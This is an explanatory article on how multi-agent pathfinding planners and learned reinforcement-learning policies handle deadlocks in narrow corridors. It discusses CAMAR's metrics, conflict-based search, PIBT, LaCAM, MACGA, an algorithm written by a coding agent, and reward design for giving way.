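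Counting wall contacts as collisions could make a large difference. In the mazes, CAMAR's independent planner with RRT* paths scores 0.971 and the one with plain RRT paths scores 0.558. RRT produces jagged paths, and an agent may scrape the wall when its controller cuts a corner. If wall contacts count, some of the 2,263 collisions could be scrapes that involve no other agent. If they don't count, an average of 14 of the 32 agents were touching another agent at any moment. A run with a single agent would settle the question, since every collision in it would have to be with a wall.

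### Two traps in CAMAR's flowtime

CAMAR's formula defines flowtime as the mean of the agents' times. No agent's time can exceed 160 steps, so the mean can't either, but the reported flowtimes go up to 2,953.

It seems safe to treat the published flowtimes as sums over agents, pooled over both team sizes. The largest possible sum is 5,120 for 32 agents and 1,280 for 8 agents. These average 3,200, just above the highest reported value. In a separate experiment with only 8 agents, Pshenitsyn and colleagues report flowtimes of up to 1,259, just under the limit of 1,280.

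Flowtimes need to be divided by the number of agents before they are compared with those from another study. For the pooled results, this gives only a rough figure. With equal numbers of 8-agent and 32-agent tasks, the average team has 20 agents, so a flowtime of 984 is about 49 steps per agent. The larger teams also dominate the pooled figure, because a delay of ten steps per agent adds 320 to the flowtime of a 32-agent run but only 80 to an 8-agent run.

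CAMAR's flowtime can also be misleading because it uses the step at which an agent *first* reaches its goal, while success depends on where the agent is at the *last* step. Suppose an agent reaches its goal at step 40 and stays there until another agent squeezes past at step 155 and pushes it away. If it hasn't returned by the last step, 160, it counts as a failure but adds only 40 to the flowtime, as a fast and successful agent would.

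A small push can turn an agent's success into failure by moving it off its goal. In the default settings of CAMAR's software, Pshenitsyn and colleagues set the goal radius to the agent's radius divided by 2.5. An agent with a radius of 5 centimetres would have to keep its centre within 2 centimetres of the goal, so a shift of a fifth of its width is enough to make it fail. Such pushes are more likely in a narrow corridor, where other agents can't go around it.

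The 8-agent results show that some agents leave their goals after reaching them. The learned policy MASAC has a success rate of 0.26, so on average 5.9 of its 8 agents are off their goals at the end. If none of these had ever arrived, they alone would add 160 steps each to the flowtime, about 947 in total. The reported flowtime for the whole team is 813, so some of them must have reached their goals earlier and then left, unless the averaging distorts the figures. Another policy, MADDPG, has a success rate of 0.00 and a flowtime of 1,241, slightly below the 1,280 it would have if no agent ever reached its goal. This also fits a few agents reaching their goals briefly and moving on.

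The scores don't show why an agent left its goal. Another agent may have pushed it, or it may have arrived too fast and overshot. Grid studies usually avoid the problem by defining arrival time as the step at which an agent reaches its goal *and stays there*. Under that definition, the agent from the example would count as unfinished in both scores.

### Agents that never arrive

Computing flowtime requires an arrival time for every agent, and a deadlocked agent has none. Averaging flowtime only over the runs that a method solved avoids this problem but favours methods that fail on difficult maps, because the average excludes their failed runs.

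Suppose two methods each control 8 agents with a limit of 160 steps. Half the runs are in open space and half involve a corridor. Method A has a flowtime of 200 in open space. In the corridor runs, two of its agents deadlock and the arrival times of the other six add up to 240 steps. Method B has a flowtime of 220 in open space and 400 in the corridor runs, where all 8 agents arrive.

| How the runs are scored | Method A | Method B |
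|---|---|---|
| Mean flowtime, each method's solved runs only | 200 | 310 |
| Mean flowtime, only runs that both solved | 200 | 220 |
| Mean flowtime, 160 steps for each unfinished agent | 380 | 310 |
| POGEMA's performance score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A looks much faster when each method is judged only on the runs it solved. Comparing only the runs that both methods solved is fairer to B because the maps are the same, but it excludes every corridor run. Counting the full 160 steps for each of A's two deadlocked agents brings A's total in a corridor run to 560 and puts B ahead. CAMAR uses this rule, which is a sensible minimum because it never gives an unfinished agent a better time than one that arrived.

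A failed run can still have a lower, and therefore better, flowtime than a successful one. Suppose the step limit is 160 and one of 8 agents stands aside for good, letting the other 7 arrive at step 20. The flowtime is 7 × 20 + 160 = 300. If all 8 take turns and arrive at step 40 on average, it is 320. With a limit of 500 steps, the failed run's flowtime would be 640, double that of the successful run. A flowtime that includes unfinished agents therefore depends on the step limit, and readers need both the limit and the success rate to interpret it.

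POGEMA's performance score for a method is the lowest sum of costs among the compared methods divided by the method's own, or zero if the method does not solve the run. In the example, A scores 1 in open space and 0 in the corridor. Under this rule, no team can gain by abandoning an agent, but a run in which 31 of 32 agents arrive gets the same zero as one in which no agent moves. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, 63% of runs would score zero. The score also changes when someone adds a better method to the comparison.

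Throughput, by contrast, is not very sensitive to deadlocks that involve only a few agents. If two of 32 agents deadlock in a side corridor early in a lifelong run and the rest carry on as before, throughput falls by only about 6%. A slightly slower team with no deadlock could have the same throughput.

None of these rules distinguishes deadlocked agents from late ones. With a limit of 160 steps, an agent that would have arrived at step 170 gets the same time as one in permanent deadlock. Repeating the runs with a limit of 320 would distinguish them, because the late agent would arrive at step 170 while the deadlocked one would add another 160 steps to the flowtime.

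## Planners that account for the other agents

Joint planners can find the plan in which agent B stands aside until A has come through the five-cell corridor. They account for the other agents in different ways, each with a different guarantee. A planner is **complete** if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and **optimal** if it returns a solution with the lowest possible cost, usually flowtime.

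### Planning in turn

Prioritised planning puts the agents in an order and plans for them one at a time. The first agent gets the shortest path through the empty map. Each later agent gets the shortest path that avoids the walls and the paths planned so far. The search therefore has to track time, so its states are pairs of a cell and a step. Cell 3 at step 3 and cell 3 at step 4 are different states, and waiting is a move from the first to the second.

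If A plans first in the five-cell corridor, it goes straight through, as it would alone. A's plan blocks every early crossing for B, so the search for B returns the plan in which B waits in the side cell and arrives at step 14. If B plans first, the roles are reversed. Both orders succeed because each agent has a side cell within reach and neither goal lies inside the corridor.

On other maps one order succeeds and the other fails. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) describes a corridor of five cells with a single side cell, next to cell 3. Agent 1 has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and agent 2 from cell 3 to cell 2.

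- If agent 1 plans first, it goes straight through and arrives at step 4. Agent 2 steps into the side cell, waits there one step while agent 1 passes, and also arrives at step 4.
- If agent 2 plans first, its shortest path is the single step to cell 2, where it stays. Agent 1 can't get out of cell 1, and the planner reports failure although a solution exists.

Sometimes prioritised planning fails whichever agent plans first. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) describes two robots that have to change places. In the same corridor, suppose A starts in cell 1 with its goal in cell 2, and B starts in cell 2 with its goal in cell 1. Whichever agent plans first takes one step to its goal and stays there, which leaves the other without a path. The solution takes five steps. B backs into the side cell, A goes past its own goal to cell 4, B leaves for cell 1, and A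 returns to cell 2. Prioritised planning can't find this solution because the first agent would have to overshoot its goal to make room for the second. The paper points out that never revising an earlier path also makes the method fast.

*Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2021) notes that finding a good order can be hard, and ten agents have 3.6 million possible orders. Even when a fixed order works, the resulting plan can be slower than the best one. Ma and colleagues construct a map on which the best solution lets agent 1 go first at one crossing and agent 2 go first at a later one. No fixed order can produce that solution, so the makespan rises from 7 to at least 8.

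Any planning order is guaranteed to work on maps that Ma and colleagues call well-formed, where every agent can wait indefinitely at its start or goal without blocking anyone. In the worst case, each agent stays at its start until all earlier agents have arrived. This requires the earlier agents' paths to avoid the starting cells of later agents, which a plain shortest path may not do. A warehouse with parking bays off the lanes can be well-formed. The five-cell example isn't, because both agents start in the mouths of the corridor.

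Planners for busy warehouses need a fallback for agents that get no path. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), such an agent follows its plain shortest path, and a repair step changes any moves that would collide. If several agents form a ring and each needs the next one's cell, they may still stall or go round in a loop even after the repair.

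### Branching on conflicts

Conflict-based search begins with the same separate paths as an independent planner and then repairs them. Li, Harabor and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Plan a shortest path for every agent alone.
2. Find a conflict, say A and B both in cell 3 at step 3.
3. Make two versions of the plan. One forbids A to be in cell 3 at step 3, and the other forbids B.
4. In each version, replan only the agent with the new constraint.
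5. Continue from the version with the lowest total cost, and stop when that version has no conflicts.

Any pair of paths without conflicts satisfies at least one of the two constraints, so branching never loses a solution. Because the search always continues from the best remaining version, the first conflict-free plan it reaches is optimal. It finds one whenever the map has a solution, but otherwise it can run forever, since there is always a longer wait to try.

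Corridors make this search very slow because a single wait only moves the conflict elsewhere. In the five-cell example, each new constraint adds one wait and raises the flowtime by 1. The separate paths have a flowtime of 14, and the lowest flowtime without a conflict is 21. The search first has to work through all the versions with flowtimes from 14 to 20, and the number of versions doubles each time the flowtime rises by 1.

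Li, Harabor and colleagues find that the number of versions grows as 2^(k+1), where k is the distance between the corridor's mouths. The five-cell corridor (k = 6) produces 128 versions, and a 20-cell corridor produces about 4.2 million with only two agents on the map.

Their remedy replaces the whole series of constraints with one pair. Let t_A be the earliest step at which A can reach the east mouth, and t_B the earliest step at which B can reach the west mouth. If there is no way round, the two versions of the plan are:

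- A may not be at the east mouth at any step from 0 to t_B + k.
- B may not be at the west mouth at any step from 0 to t_A + k.

In the example, each ban lasts until step 12, which leaves the plan in which one agent stands aside. The search finds this solution after branching once. If an agent has a quicker way round, its ban ends early enough for it to take that route.

These bans are safe because two agents that both reached the far ends of the corridor by step 12 would have met inside it. Li, Harabor and colleagues prove that the search stays complete and optimal. They put the ban on the exit because a ban on the entrance could exclude an optimal solution in which an agent enters the corridor, backs out for the other and goes in again. Combined with similar rules for open rectangles and for agents parked on their goals, the corridor rule reduced the number of versions examined by up to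 four orders of magnitude.

The rule still handles only one pair at a time. With two agents at each end of a corridor, there are four conflicting pairs, and the search has to branch three times. *Multi-Agent Corridor Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ni and Ye, 2026) sorts the agents by direction and constrains a whole group at once. One branch holds back all the eastbound agents, and the other holds back all the westbound ones. Each agent's ban lasts as long as the longest ban it would get from any single opposing agent.

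Ni and Ye compared this with the pairwise rule and one other solver on mazes, rooms, warehouses and game maps, counting an instance as a success if it was solved within 100 seconds. They report success rates 8 to 40% higher and runtimes 14 to 67% lower. In their averages for each team size, the runtime reductions range from 10 to 63%. In mazes with 20 agents, the mean runtime fell from 22.5 to 8.4 seconds and the number of versions from 267 to 59. On an empty map, the number of versions stayed at 1,610, and looking for corridor groups only added time.

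Ni and Ye also offer a proof that the group constraint preserves optimality, but the constraint as printed can exclude the best plan. Suppose a corridor has k = 10 and no way around it. Two eastbound agents reach the west mouth at steps 0 and 15, and a westbound agent reaches the east mouth at step 9. The best plan alternates directions: the first eastbound agent crosses, then the westbound agent after a delay of 2 steps, then the second eastbound agent after a delay of 7, for a total delay of 9. The group constraint bans either both eastbound agents from the east mouth until step 29 or the westbound agent from the west mouth until step 35. The alternating plan breaks both bans, and the best remaining plan has a total delay of 17. The speed gains are still useful, but the solutions may not be optimal when traffic in a corridor should alternate.

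### Choosing one step at a time

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes PIBT, a planner that repeatedly chooses each agent's next cell instead of planning whole paths.

An agent's priority rises by 1 at every step until it reaches its goal, and then drops back below 1. A small fixed fraction, different for each agent, breaks ties. The agents choose in order of priority, and each takes the unclaimed neighbouring cell closest to its goal, or stays where it is. If the chosen cell holds an agent that hasn't moved or chosen yet, that agent inherits the higher priority and has to choose immediately. It may not stay in that cell or swap places with the first agent. If it has nowhere to go, it reports this back, and the first agent tries its next-best cell.

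With A slightly ahead of B in priority, the five-cell corridor goes like this:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 | Both have moved towards their goals |
| 3 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | A takes cell 3, so B waits |
| 4 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | A claims B's cell, and B backs up |
| 5 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 (east mouth) | The same again |
| 6 | Cell 6 (east mouth) | Side cell | B leaves the corridor |
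| 7 | Goal | Cell 6 (east mouth) | The way is clear for B |
| 14 | Goal | Goal | B has crossed |

The arrival times match those of the best plan, although B takes some needless steps into the corridor and back. The priorities determine which agent gives way, and they stay in force until that agent is out of the corridor. If three agents had followed B into the corridor, the inherited priority would pass down the line and all four would back out together, provided the last one had room.

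This run depended on a lucky choice at step 6. B could instead have backed from the east mouth into A's goal cell, which is just as far from B's own goal. If that cell is a dead end, B cannot get out when A claims it, so A waits at the mouth and neither agent moves again.

Okumura and colleagues prove that every agent eventually reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop. The agent with the highest priority can then always advance, because the agents ahead of it can shift around the loop. Each agent arrives within D × N steps, where D is the greatest distance between two cells and N is the number of agents. A corridor that is the only link between two areas fails the condition. Adding a second corridor between the same areas can fix this, because the two form a loop.

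PIBT's guarantee is that each agent eventually reaches its goal, but the agents may not all be on their goals at the same time, because a later agent can push an earlier one off. This matters little in a warehouse, where an agent gets a new task on arrival, but it makes PIBT incomplete for the standard problem, which requires all agents to be on their goals at once. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) extends guaranteed arrival to maps with branching dead ends by giving some agents temporary priorities.

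PIBT has a weaker guarantee but is very fast. Okumura and colleagues solved problems with 1,000 agents on a map of 530 by 481 cells in at most 5 seconds on an ordinary laptop. PIBT can also act as a collision shield for a learned policy.

### Searching over whole configurations

A configuration lists the cells of all agents at one moment. The five-cell example starts in the configuration "A in cell 0, B in cell 6", and a solution is a route from there to "A on its goal, B on its goal". Ordinary graph search could find such a route, but with N agents on a grid, each configuration can have up to 5^N successors.

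LaCAM avoids listing all of a configuration's possible successors at once. Okumura (2023), in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, explains that it uses PIBT to generate one promising successor and moves on to it. If the search returns to a configuration, it adds a constraint that fixes one agent's next cell, and PIBT chooses the other agents' moves. The search adds more constraints on later visits until it has tried every possible successor.

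This gets the agents out of the dead end above. With A at the east mouth and B in A's goal cell, PIBT returns the same configuration. Because LaCAM has already recorded that configuration, it starts adding constraints. One of them sends A back to cell 5, which lets B return to the mouth. From there, another constraint puts B in the side cell, and both agents can finish.

LaCAM is complete on every map. Because the number of configurations is finite, it can also establish that a problem has no solution, although this may take far too long in practice. An extended version, LaCAM*, keeps searching after the first solution and eventually reaches an optimal one. Okumura proves this for costs that add up from step to step. Flowtime isn't such a cost, because if an agent parks on its goal and later steps aside, the time it spent parked also counts. LaCAM* instead counts the steps that agents spend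 away from their goals or moving onto or off them.

The original LaCAM was weak in narrow corridors because PIBT can get into a livelock there, where two agents reach their goals in turn but never at the same time. The search then needs a long series of constraints to break the livelock. Okumura adds a rule for two agents that must swap places in a corridor. They move together to a junction with at least three exits and pass each other there. The agent that has to retreat reverses its order of preferred cells and pulls the other along behind it.

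On a large warehouse map, the median results were as follows:

| Agents | Search steps without the rule | Search steps with the rule | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 374 | 366 | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |
| 300 | 54,802 | 392 | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 500 | 181,459 | 410 | 18.1 s | 0.5 s |

With 100 agents, the rule takes more time than it saves, but with 500 it makes the search 36 times faster. Okumura then ran LaCAM* with this rule on 13,900 standard problems with up to 1,000 agents, and it solved 99% of them within ten seconds. All its failures were on a single map, a maze with corridors one cell wide.

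### Clearing the corridor first

*Multi-Agent Corridor Generating Algorithm* (2025), by Pertzovsky, Stern and colleagues, presents MACGA, which is designed for the places PIBT's guarantee doesn't cover. MACGA finds separating cells, which are cells whose removal would disconnect the map. If a one-lane corridor is the only link between two rooms, every cell in it is separating. MACGA treats a string of separating cells, with an ordinary cell at each end, as a corridor.

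Suppose agent A is heading east through such a corridor and three westbound agents are already inside. MACGA reserves the corridor for A and searches for a separate free cell outside it for each of the three. Their escape routes cannot cross cells that another agent is due to use. If all three searches succeed, the agents move out, and A enters each cell as soon as it is free. If a search fails because there is no way out, A gets a temporary goal in the nearest free cell that isn't separating, so it moves away and may unblock the others. An agent that reaches its goal goes to the back of the queue.

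Pertzovsky and colleagues prove that every agent using MACGA reaches its goal at some point if the map has more free cells than its longest corridor and the agent at the head of the queue is not standing on a separating cell. As with PIBT, the agents may never all be on their goals at the same time, so MACGA is incomplete. Each planning round takes modest computation, but the number of rounds is unlimited.

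The experiments used six maps of 32 by 32 cells, 100 to 700 agents and a 30-second time limit. In one maze, MACGA solved most of the problems with 450 agents, while prioritised planning, PIBT, LaCAM, LaCAM* and a fifth method solved none. On the empty map, the LaCAM methods were faster. MACGA's solutions often had a much higher makespan than the others', but combining MACGA with PIBT outside the corridors brought the makespan close to theirs. All the programs were in Python, although Okumura wrote LaCAM* in C++. Python is slow, which probably hurt LaCAM most because it relies on searching many configurations.

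### Algorithms written by coding agents

*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, October 2026) describes algorithms for this problem that AI coding agents largely wrote. The researchers gave a coding agent the objective, the constraints and a simulator. The agent proposed a change, wrote the code, ran it, looked for bottlenecks in the recorded movements and tried again, with occasional direction from people. Each candidate program had to pass tests for collisions, deadlocks and computing time, then short simulations, then longer ones with several random task streams. The finished program runs without a language model.

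The first test was a 2024 competition in which robots receive new tasks continuously. The agent started from existing code, including PIBT. The table gives the mean number of tasks completed in eight runs, next to the better of two winning entries from the competition:

| Robots | Better competition entry | New algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 687 | 737 | 7% |
| 200 | 1,219 | 1,357 | 11% |
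| 400 | 2,384 | 2,648 | 11% |
| 700 | 2,611 | 2,790 | 7% |
| 800 | 3,151 | 4,253 | 35% |

The headline gain of 35% comes only from the most crowded case. That map has 819 free cells, so 800 robots leave only 19 empty. Early versions completed only 54 tasks there because of deadlocks and searches that ran out of time. Turning waiting robots towards their next move in advance raised this to about 2,400, and scoring moves in short simulations later raised it past 4,000. The search for the algorithm took 42 hours and cost about $700. The algorithm includes settings tuned to the map, but after retuning, it did almost as well on a new layout.

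The second test used simulated warehouses from the logistics company KNAPP, which employs some of the researchers. The robots have realistic shapes and start and finish their movements at different times. With the largest fleet, 65 robots, the new algorithm completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for KNAPP's software, a gain of 58.9%. It also outperformed KNAPP's software on five other layouts, by up to several hundred percent, but KNAPP had not tuned its software for those layouts, so those results are weak evidence of how good the new algorithm is. This search took 178 hours and cost about $4,800.

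The warehouse algorithm, CGAR, comes with a proof. At the start, it selects a network of safe standing positions, called core nodes, with more nodes than robots. It then allows a movement only if two conditions hold:

- The space that the robot sweeps through doesn't overlap with a stationary robot or with the space that any other moving robot sweeps through.
- After the movement, there is still a plan that brings all robots back to core nodes.

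The second condition stops a robot from entering a corridor if doing so would create a deadlock. If the oldest goal stays open too long, CGAR pauses normal traffic, returns all robots to core nodes and moves the waiting robot to its goal by shifting the others out of the way, as in a sliding puzzle. Eder and colleagues prove that robots never collide and that each finishes every goal in finite time, unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces the goal.

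CGAR checks the proof's assumptions about the map when it starts. Robots on different core nodes must not overlap, the paths between nodes must be clear of other nodes, and every node must be reachable from every other. For each move from one node to the next, at least as many nodes as there are robots must also be reachable from the second node without going back through the first. So if a single two-way corridor joins two halves of a warehouse, each half needs enough nodes for the entire fleet. All six warehouses passed these checks.

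The remaining assumptions are that every movement eventually finishes, that the robots start in positions from which they can return to core nodes, that every goal can be reached from some core node without disturbing robots on the others, and that the code for the safety checks is correct. Two of the warehouses have a few storage places that violate the condition on goals unless one or two extra nodes stay empty, and Eder and colleagues explain how to extend the proof to these cases. If a robot breaks down in a lane, its movement never finishes, so the others may wait behind it indefinitely, though they won't hit it.

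A finite-time guarantee can still allow very slow progress. The first version of CGAR followed the guarantee so strictly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed almost no orders. Later gains came from letting more robots move at once while keeping a way back.

### What joint planning costs

Optimal planners soon run out of time as teams grow. In the room maps that Ni and Ye tested, the two solvers whose runtimes they compare both solved 50 problems with 10 agents within the time limit, but only 4 with 40 agents. Faster planners produce longer routes. Okumura compared LaCAM* with a solver based on conflict-based search on a 32-by-32 grid. With 50 agents, LaCAM* found its first solution in 1 millisecond, compared with 88 for the other solver, but its solution took 159 steps more than the sum of the agents' shortest paths, compared with 25. After 30 seconds, the excess was 118 steps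 for LaCAM* and 24 for the other solver. With 150 agents, LaCAM* solved all of the problems and the other solver solved none.

A central planner also needs a reliable connection to every agent. PIBT needs less connectivity because it settles each move among neighbouring agents, and Okumura and colleagues consider it well suited to running on the agents themselves.

Plans with fixed times can also fail when an agent is late. In the best plan for the five-cell corridor, B enters the east mouth at step 7, just as A leaves it. If A loses one step inside the corridor and B keeps to its schedule, both are in the mouth at step 7. A spare step for B would prevent this collision but raise flowtime, so an optimal planner leaves it out. CGAR's rule about swept space prevents such collisions however long a movement takes. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) uses priority inheritance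 for agents whose timing is uncertain.

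## How learned policies are trained to give way

A learned policy runs without a central planner, so training has to produce the behaviour that a joint planner finds by search, such as agent B standing aside until agent A has come through the five-cell corridor. In reinforcement learning, this depends on whether the reward favours giving way and whether the agents ever discover it.

### What the reward pays for

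In CAMAR, Pshenitsyn and colleagues give each agent a reward at every step. It is the sum of four terms:

- −1 if the agent is touching anything, including a wall
- +0.5 if the agent is on its goal
- another +0.5 if all agents are on their goals
- a progress term, which is the reduction in the agent's straight-line distance to its goal, multiplied by a coefficient that the user sets

The progress term is negative when the agent moves away from its goal. Over a whole run, it adds up to the coefficient times the difference between the starting and final distances to the goal. Two runs that start at the same distance and end on the goal therefore earn the same total progress reward, whatever detours they include. This is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but training usually discounts later rewards.

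Suppose an agent can either wait for another agent or push through, and pushing takes k steps of contact but brings it to its goal m steps earlier. The agent loses k points for the contact and gains m/2 for arriving earlier, so if we ignore discounting, pushing earns more than waiting only if m > 2k. With five steps of contact, for example, the agent would have to arrive more than ten steps earlier.

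In the five-cell corridor, giving way delays B by seven steps, which lowers its reward by 3.5 points. If pushing could save all seven steps, B would earn more by pushing, even with up to three steps of contact. When B is the last agent to arrive, its arrival also starts the team bonus, so each step saved is worth a full point and B would earn more by pushing even with up to six steps of contact. B's reward doesn't include the penalty that A receives for the same contact.

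The next table shows the reward, without the progress term, for four outcomes in this corridor over 160 steps. An agent that arrives at step t spends the remaining 160 − t steps on its goal.

| Outcome | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| B waits outside; they arrive at steps 7 and 14 | 149.5 | 146 |
| B stands aside for good; A arrives at step 7 | 76.5 | 0 |
| They stop face to face without touching | 0 | 0 |
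| They press against each other from step 20 on | −140 | −140 |

Taking turns is by far the best outcome for both agents, so the reward does not favour deadlock. But B gets 0 at every step it waits to let A pass, and less than 0 if it has to back away from its goal, while A benefits immediately. B is rewarded for A's arrival only through the team bonus, which requires every agent on the map to be on its goal. In a typical run in CAMAR's mazes, at least one agent never reaches its goal, so the agents rarely receive the bonus.

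### How a contact penalty can keep agents away

An agent that never enters the corridor earns 0, which is better than the penalty for a long collision. Suppose B is in a large team and can't count on the team bonus. It gains 73 points if it gets through and loses 140 if it fails. Entering is better than staying outside only if B succeeds more than 66% of the time, since 140/(140 + 73) = 0.66. If a failed attempt means only ten steps of contact, the threshold is 12%.

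An untrained policy may well be below either threshold. Training then makes it enter less often, so it has fewer attempts to learn from and can end up staying outside. A smaller penalty would lower the threshold but also do less to discourage pushing. At −0.1 per step of contact, ten steps of pushing would increase the total reward if they saved more than two steps.

In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, a large and a small robot have to cross a passage with one large and one small gap. When both robots used the same policy, they never crossed, because unavoidable collisions deterred them. With separate policies, each robot learned to use the gap that fitted it. In CAMAR, the ISAC policy has almost no collisions but seldom reaches its goals. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suggest this may be because it focuses on smooth motion and reducing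 risk. *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), a paper on fast navigation in narrow spaces, states that many multi-robot systems deadlock in such spaces because they are trying to stay safe.

*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* reports how often a learned navigator fails in narrow spaces on its own. The navigator's reward has a progress term and penalties for collisions and movements likely to cause them, but no term for giving way. A run counted as a success if all robots arrived within 1,000 steps without a collision. In the 5-metre corridor, four robots succeeded in 9% of runs, and six or eight robots never did. At the doorway, the success rate was 16% with four robots, 48% with six and 39% with eight. The exact figures, such as 15.63%, can't come from the stated 100 runs per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

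### Why mazes are hard to learn

CAMAR measures progress by straight-line distance to the goal, which is misleading in a maze. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away behind a wall, and the only route to it begins with 5 metres in the opposite direction. The agent's distance to the goal first grows from 3 metres to 8, so the progress term is negative for the whole first leg. Close to the wall, every unobstructed move brings an immediate penalty. To learn to make these moves anyway, the policy needs a critic that predicts the later reward, and the critic can learn to predict it only from runs that reached the goal.

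Such runs are rare early in training. If an untrained agent moves back and forth at random in a corridor closed at one end, it needs 400 steps on average to get 20 cells from the closed end, but a CAMAR run lasts 160 steps. Pshenitsyn and colleagues also note that narrow passages make rewards sparse.

In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) measured how much sparse rewards matter in Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup in a grid kitchen. The agents learn a series of kitchens one after another. Their score is the number of soups delivered, scaled so that 1 is the estimated best a single agent could do. On easy kitchens, they scored 0.90 with small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and 0.19 with a reward only for deliveries.

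Training on easier kitchen maps first may also help. On the hardest maps, agents trained this way scored 0.65, compared with 0.33 for agents trained only on hard maps. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Measuring progress along the shortest route around the walls would fix the problem with detours, but an agent that backs out of a corridor to let another through moves away from its goal by that measure too.

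### When all agents share one network

In CAMAR's main experiments, all agents use the same network weights. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this practice back to 1993. Sharing weights saves data because every agent's experience improves the same policy. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the drawback that all agents act from one network regardless of their local situation. At a doorway, that network has to make one agent go and the other wait.

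If two agents have identical observations, a shared network gives them identical action probabilities. If each chooses "go" with probability p, they choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If each takes its most probable action instead, they always choose the same action.

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) tested IPPO, MAPPO and MASAC, three of the learning methods in CAMAR, on a one-step game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. The players succeeded half the time when they drew their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and never when they took the most probable action. Agents that draw their actions at random may therefore get out of a tie at a doorway where they would otherwise stay stuck forever.

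Patil and colleagues propose a remedy in which each agent draws a random number at every step and broadcasts it. Each agent then ignores information about agents with lower numbers, so the agents no longer have the same input. The agents always succeeded with this ranking, but they did no better than before when ordinary random noise was added to the network instead. Because the ranking changes at every step, it would run into the same difficulty in a long corridor as any repeated random draw.

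Agents can also break the tie by choosing one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. This solved the game too, but something has to determine the order, as in prioritised planning. Alternatively, researchers can add an identifying number to each agent's observation so that the network can learn a rule such as "the lower number goes first".

Identical observations are less common in corridors than in this game. CAMAR's observation formula uses map directions, so when two agents face each other, one has its goal to the east and the other to the west. A shared network could learn that eastbound agents go first. If observations were relative to each robot's heading, two robots in mirror-image positions could have the same input, and the network could not learn such a rule. In a food-gathering task by Patil and colleagues, where food reappeared at random places, agents did about as well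 without the random ranking because their situations already differed.

### What a centralised critic adds

IPPO and MAPPO are both versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO repeats these steps:

1. The agents act under the current policy for a while and record what happens.
2. For each action, the algorithm takes the reward that followed and subtracts the critic's estimate of future reward. The difference is the action's **advantage**.
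3. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one.
4. It limits each update by giving no credit for moving an action's probability beyond a set range, for example 20% above or below its old value.

IPPO gives the critic only one agent's observation, and MAPPO uses a centralised critic.

Suppose B is at the entrance to a corridor too long for B to see the far end. A is inside half the time, and B has almost always entered so far. Entering brings a total reward of 75 if the corridor is empty and −20 if A is inside. The IPPO critic can't distinguish the two cases, so it estimates their average, 27.5, whereas the MAPPO critic estimates 75 when the corridor is empty and −20 when A is inside.

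| B's action | Corridor | Reward | Advantage in IPPO | Advantage in MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Empty | 75 | +47.5 | 0 |
| Enters | A inside | −20 | −47.5 | 0 |
| Waits | Empty | 74 | +46.5 | −1 |
| Waits | A inside | 72 | +44.5 | +92 |

On average, waiting has an advantage of 45.5 with either critic, and entering has an advantage of 0, so both methods make B more likely to wait. But in IPPO the advantage of entering varies by 95 points depending on where A is, and training needs more samples to average out this noise. The MAPPO critic removes this noise for entering, although B still has to act without knowing whether the corridor is empty.

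This benefit depends on how well the critic uses the extra information. Tomilin and colleagues used eight methods for learning one kitchen after another in MEAL, where every agent already observes the whole kitchen. MAPPO scored higher than IPPO with only two of them.

### CAMAR's test with separate critics

CAMAR also includes two off-policy methods, DDPG and SAC, which store past experience and reuse it, while PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Their critics estimate the future reward of taking an action in a given situation, and training moves the policy towards actions with high estimates. DDPG learns a single action for each observation and adds noise to explore. SAC learns a distribution over actions, with a bonus for keeping it varied. The critic receives one agent's observation and action in IDDPG and ISAC, and those of all agents in MADDPG and MASAC.

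The centralised versions did badly, so Pshenitsyn and colleagues ran a further test with 8 agents on maps with scattered obstacles. They compared a variant in which all agents shared one critic with a variant in which each agent had its own critic that still received information from all agents. The success rate is the share of agents on their goals at the end.

| Method | Critic's input | Critic | Success rate | Total reward |
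|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDDPG | One agent | Shared | 0.77 | 266 |
| ISAC | One agent | Shared | 0.21 | 92 |
| MADDPG | All agents | Shared | 0.00 | −1.1 |
| MADDPG | All agents | Separate | 0.00 | −0.9 |
| MASAC | All agents | Shared | 0.26 | 67 |
| MASAC | All agents | Separate | 0.44 | 193 |

Pshenitsyn and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. First, the shared critic learns to predict the average reward of all agents, which blurs the effect of any one agent's action. With 8 agents, one step of contact by one agent changes that average by only 0.125. Second, the critic's input is long because it combines the observations and actions of all agents, and the networks are fairly small.

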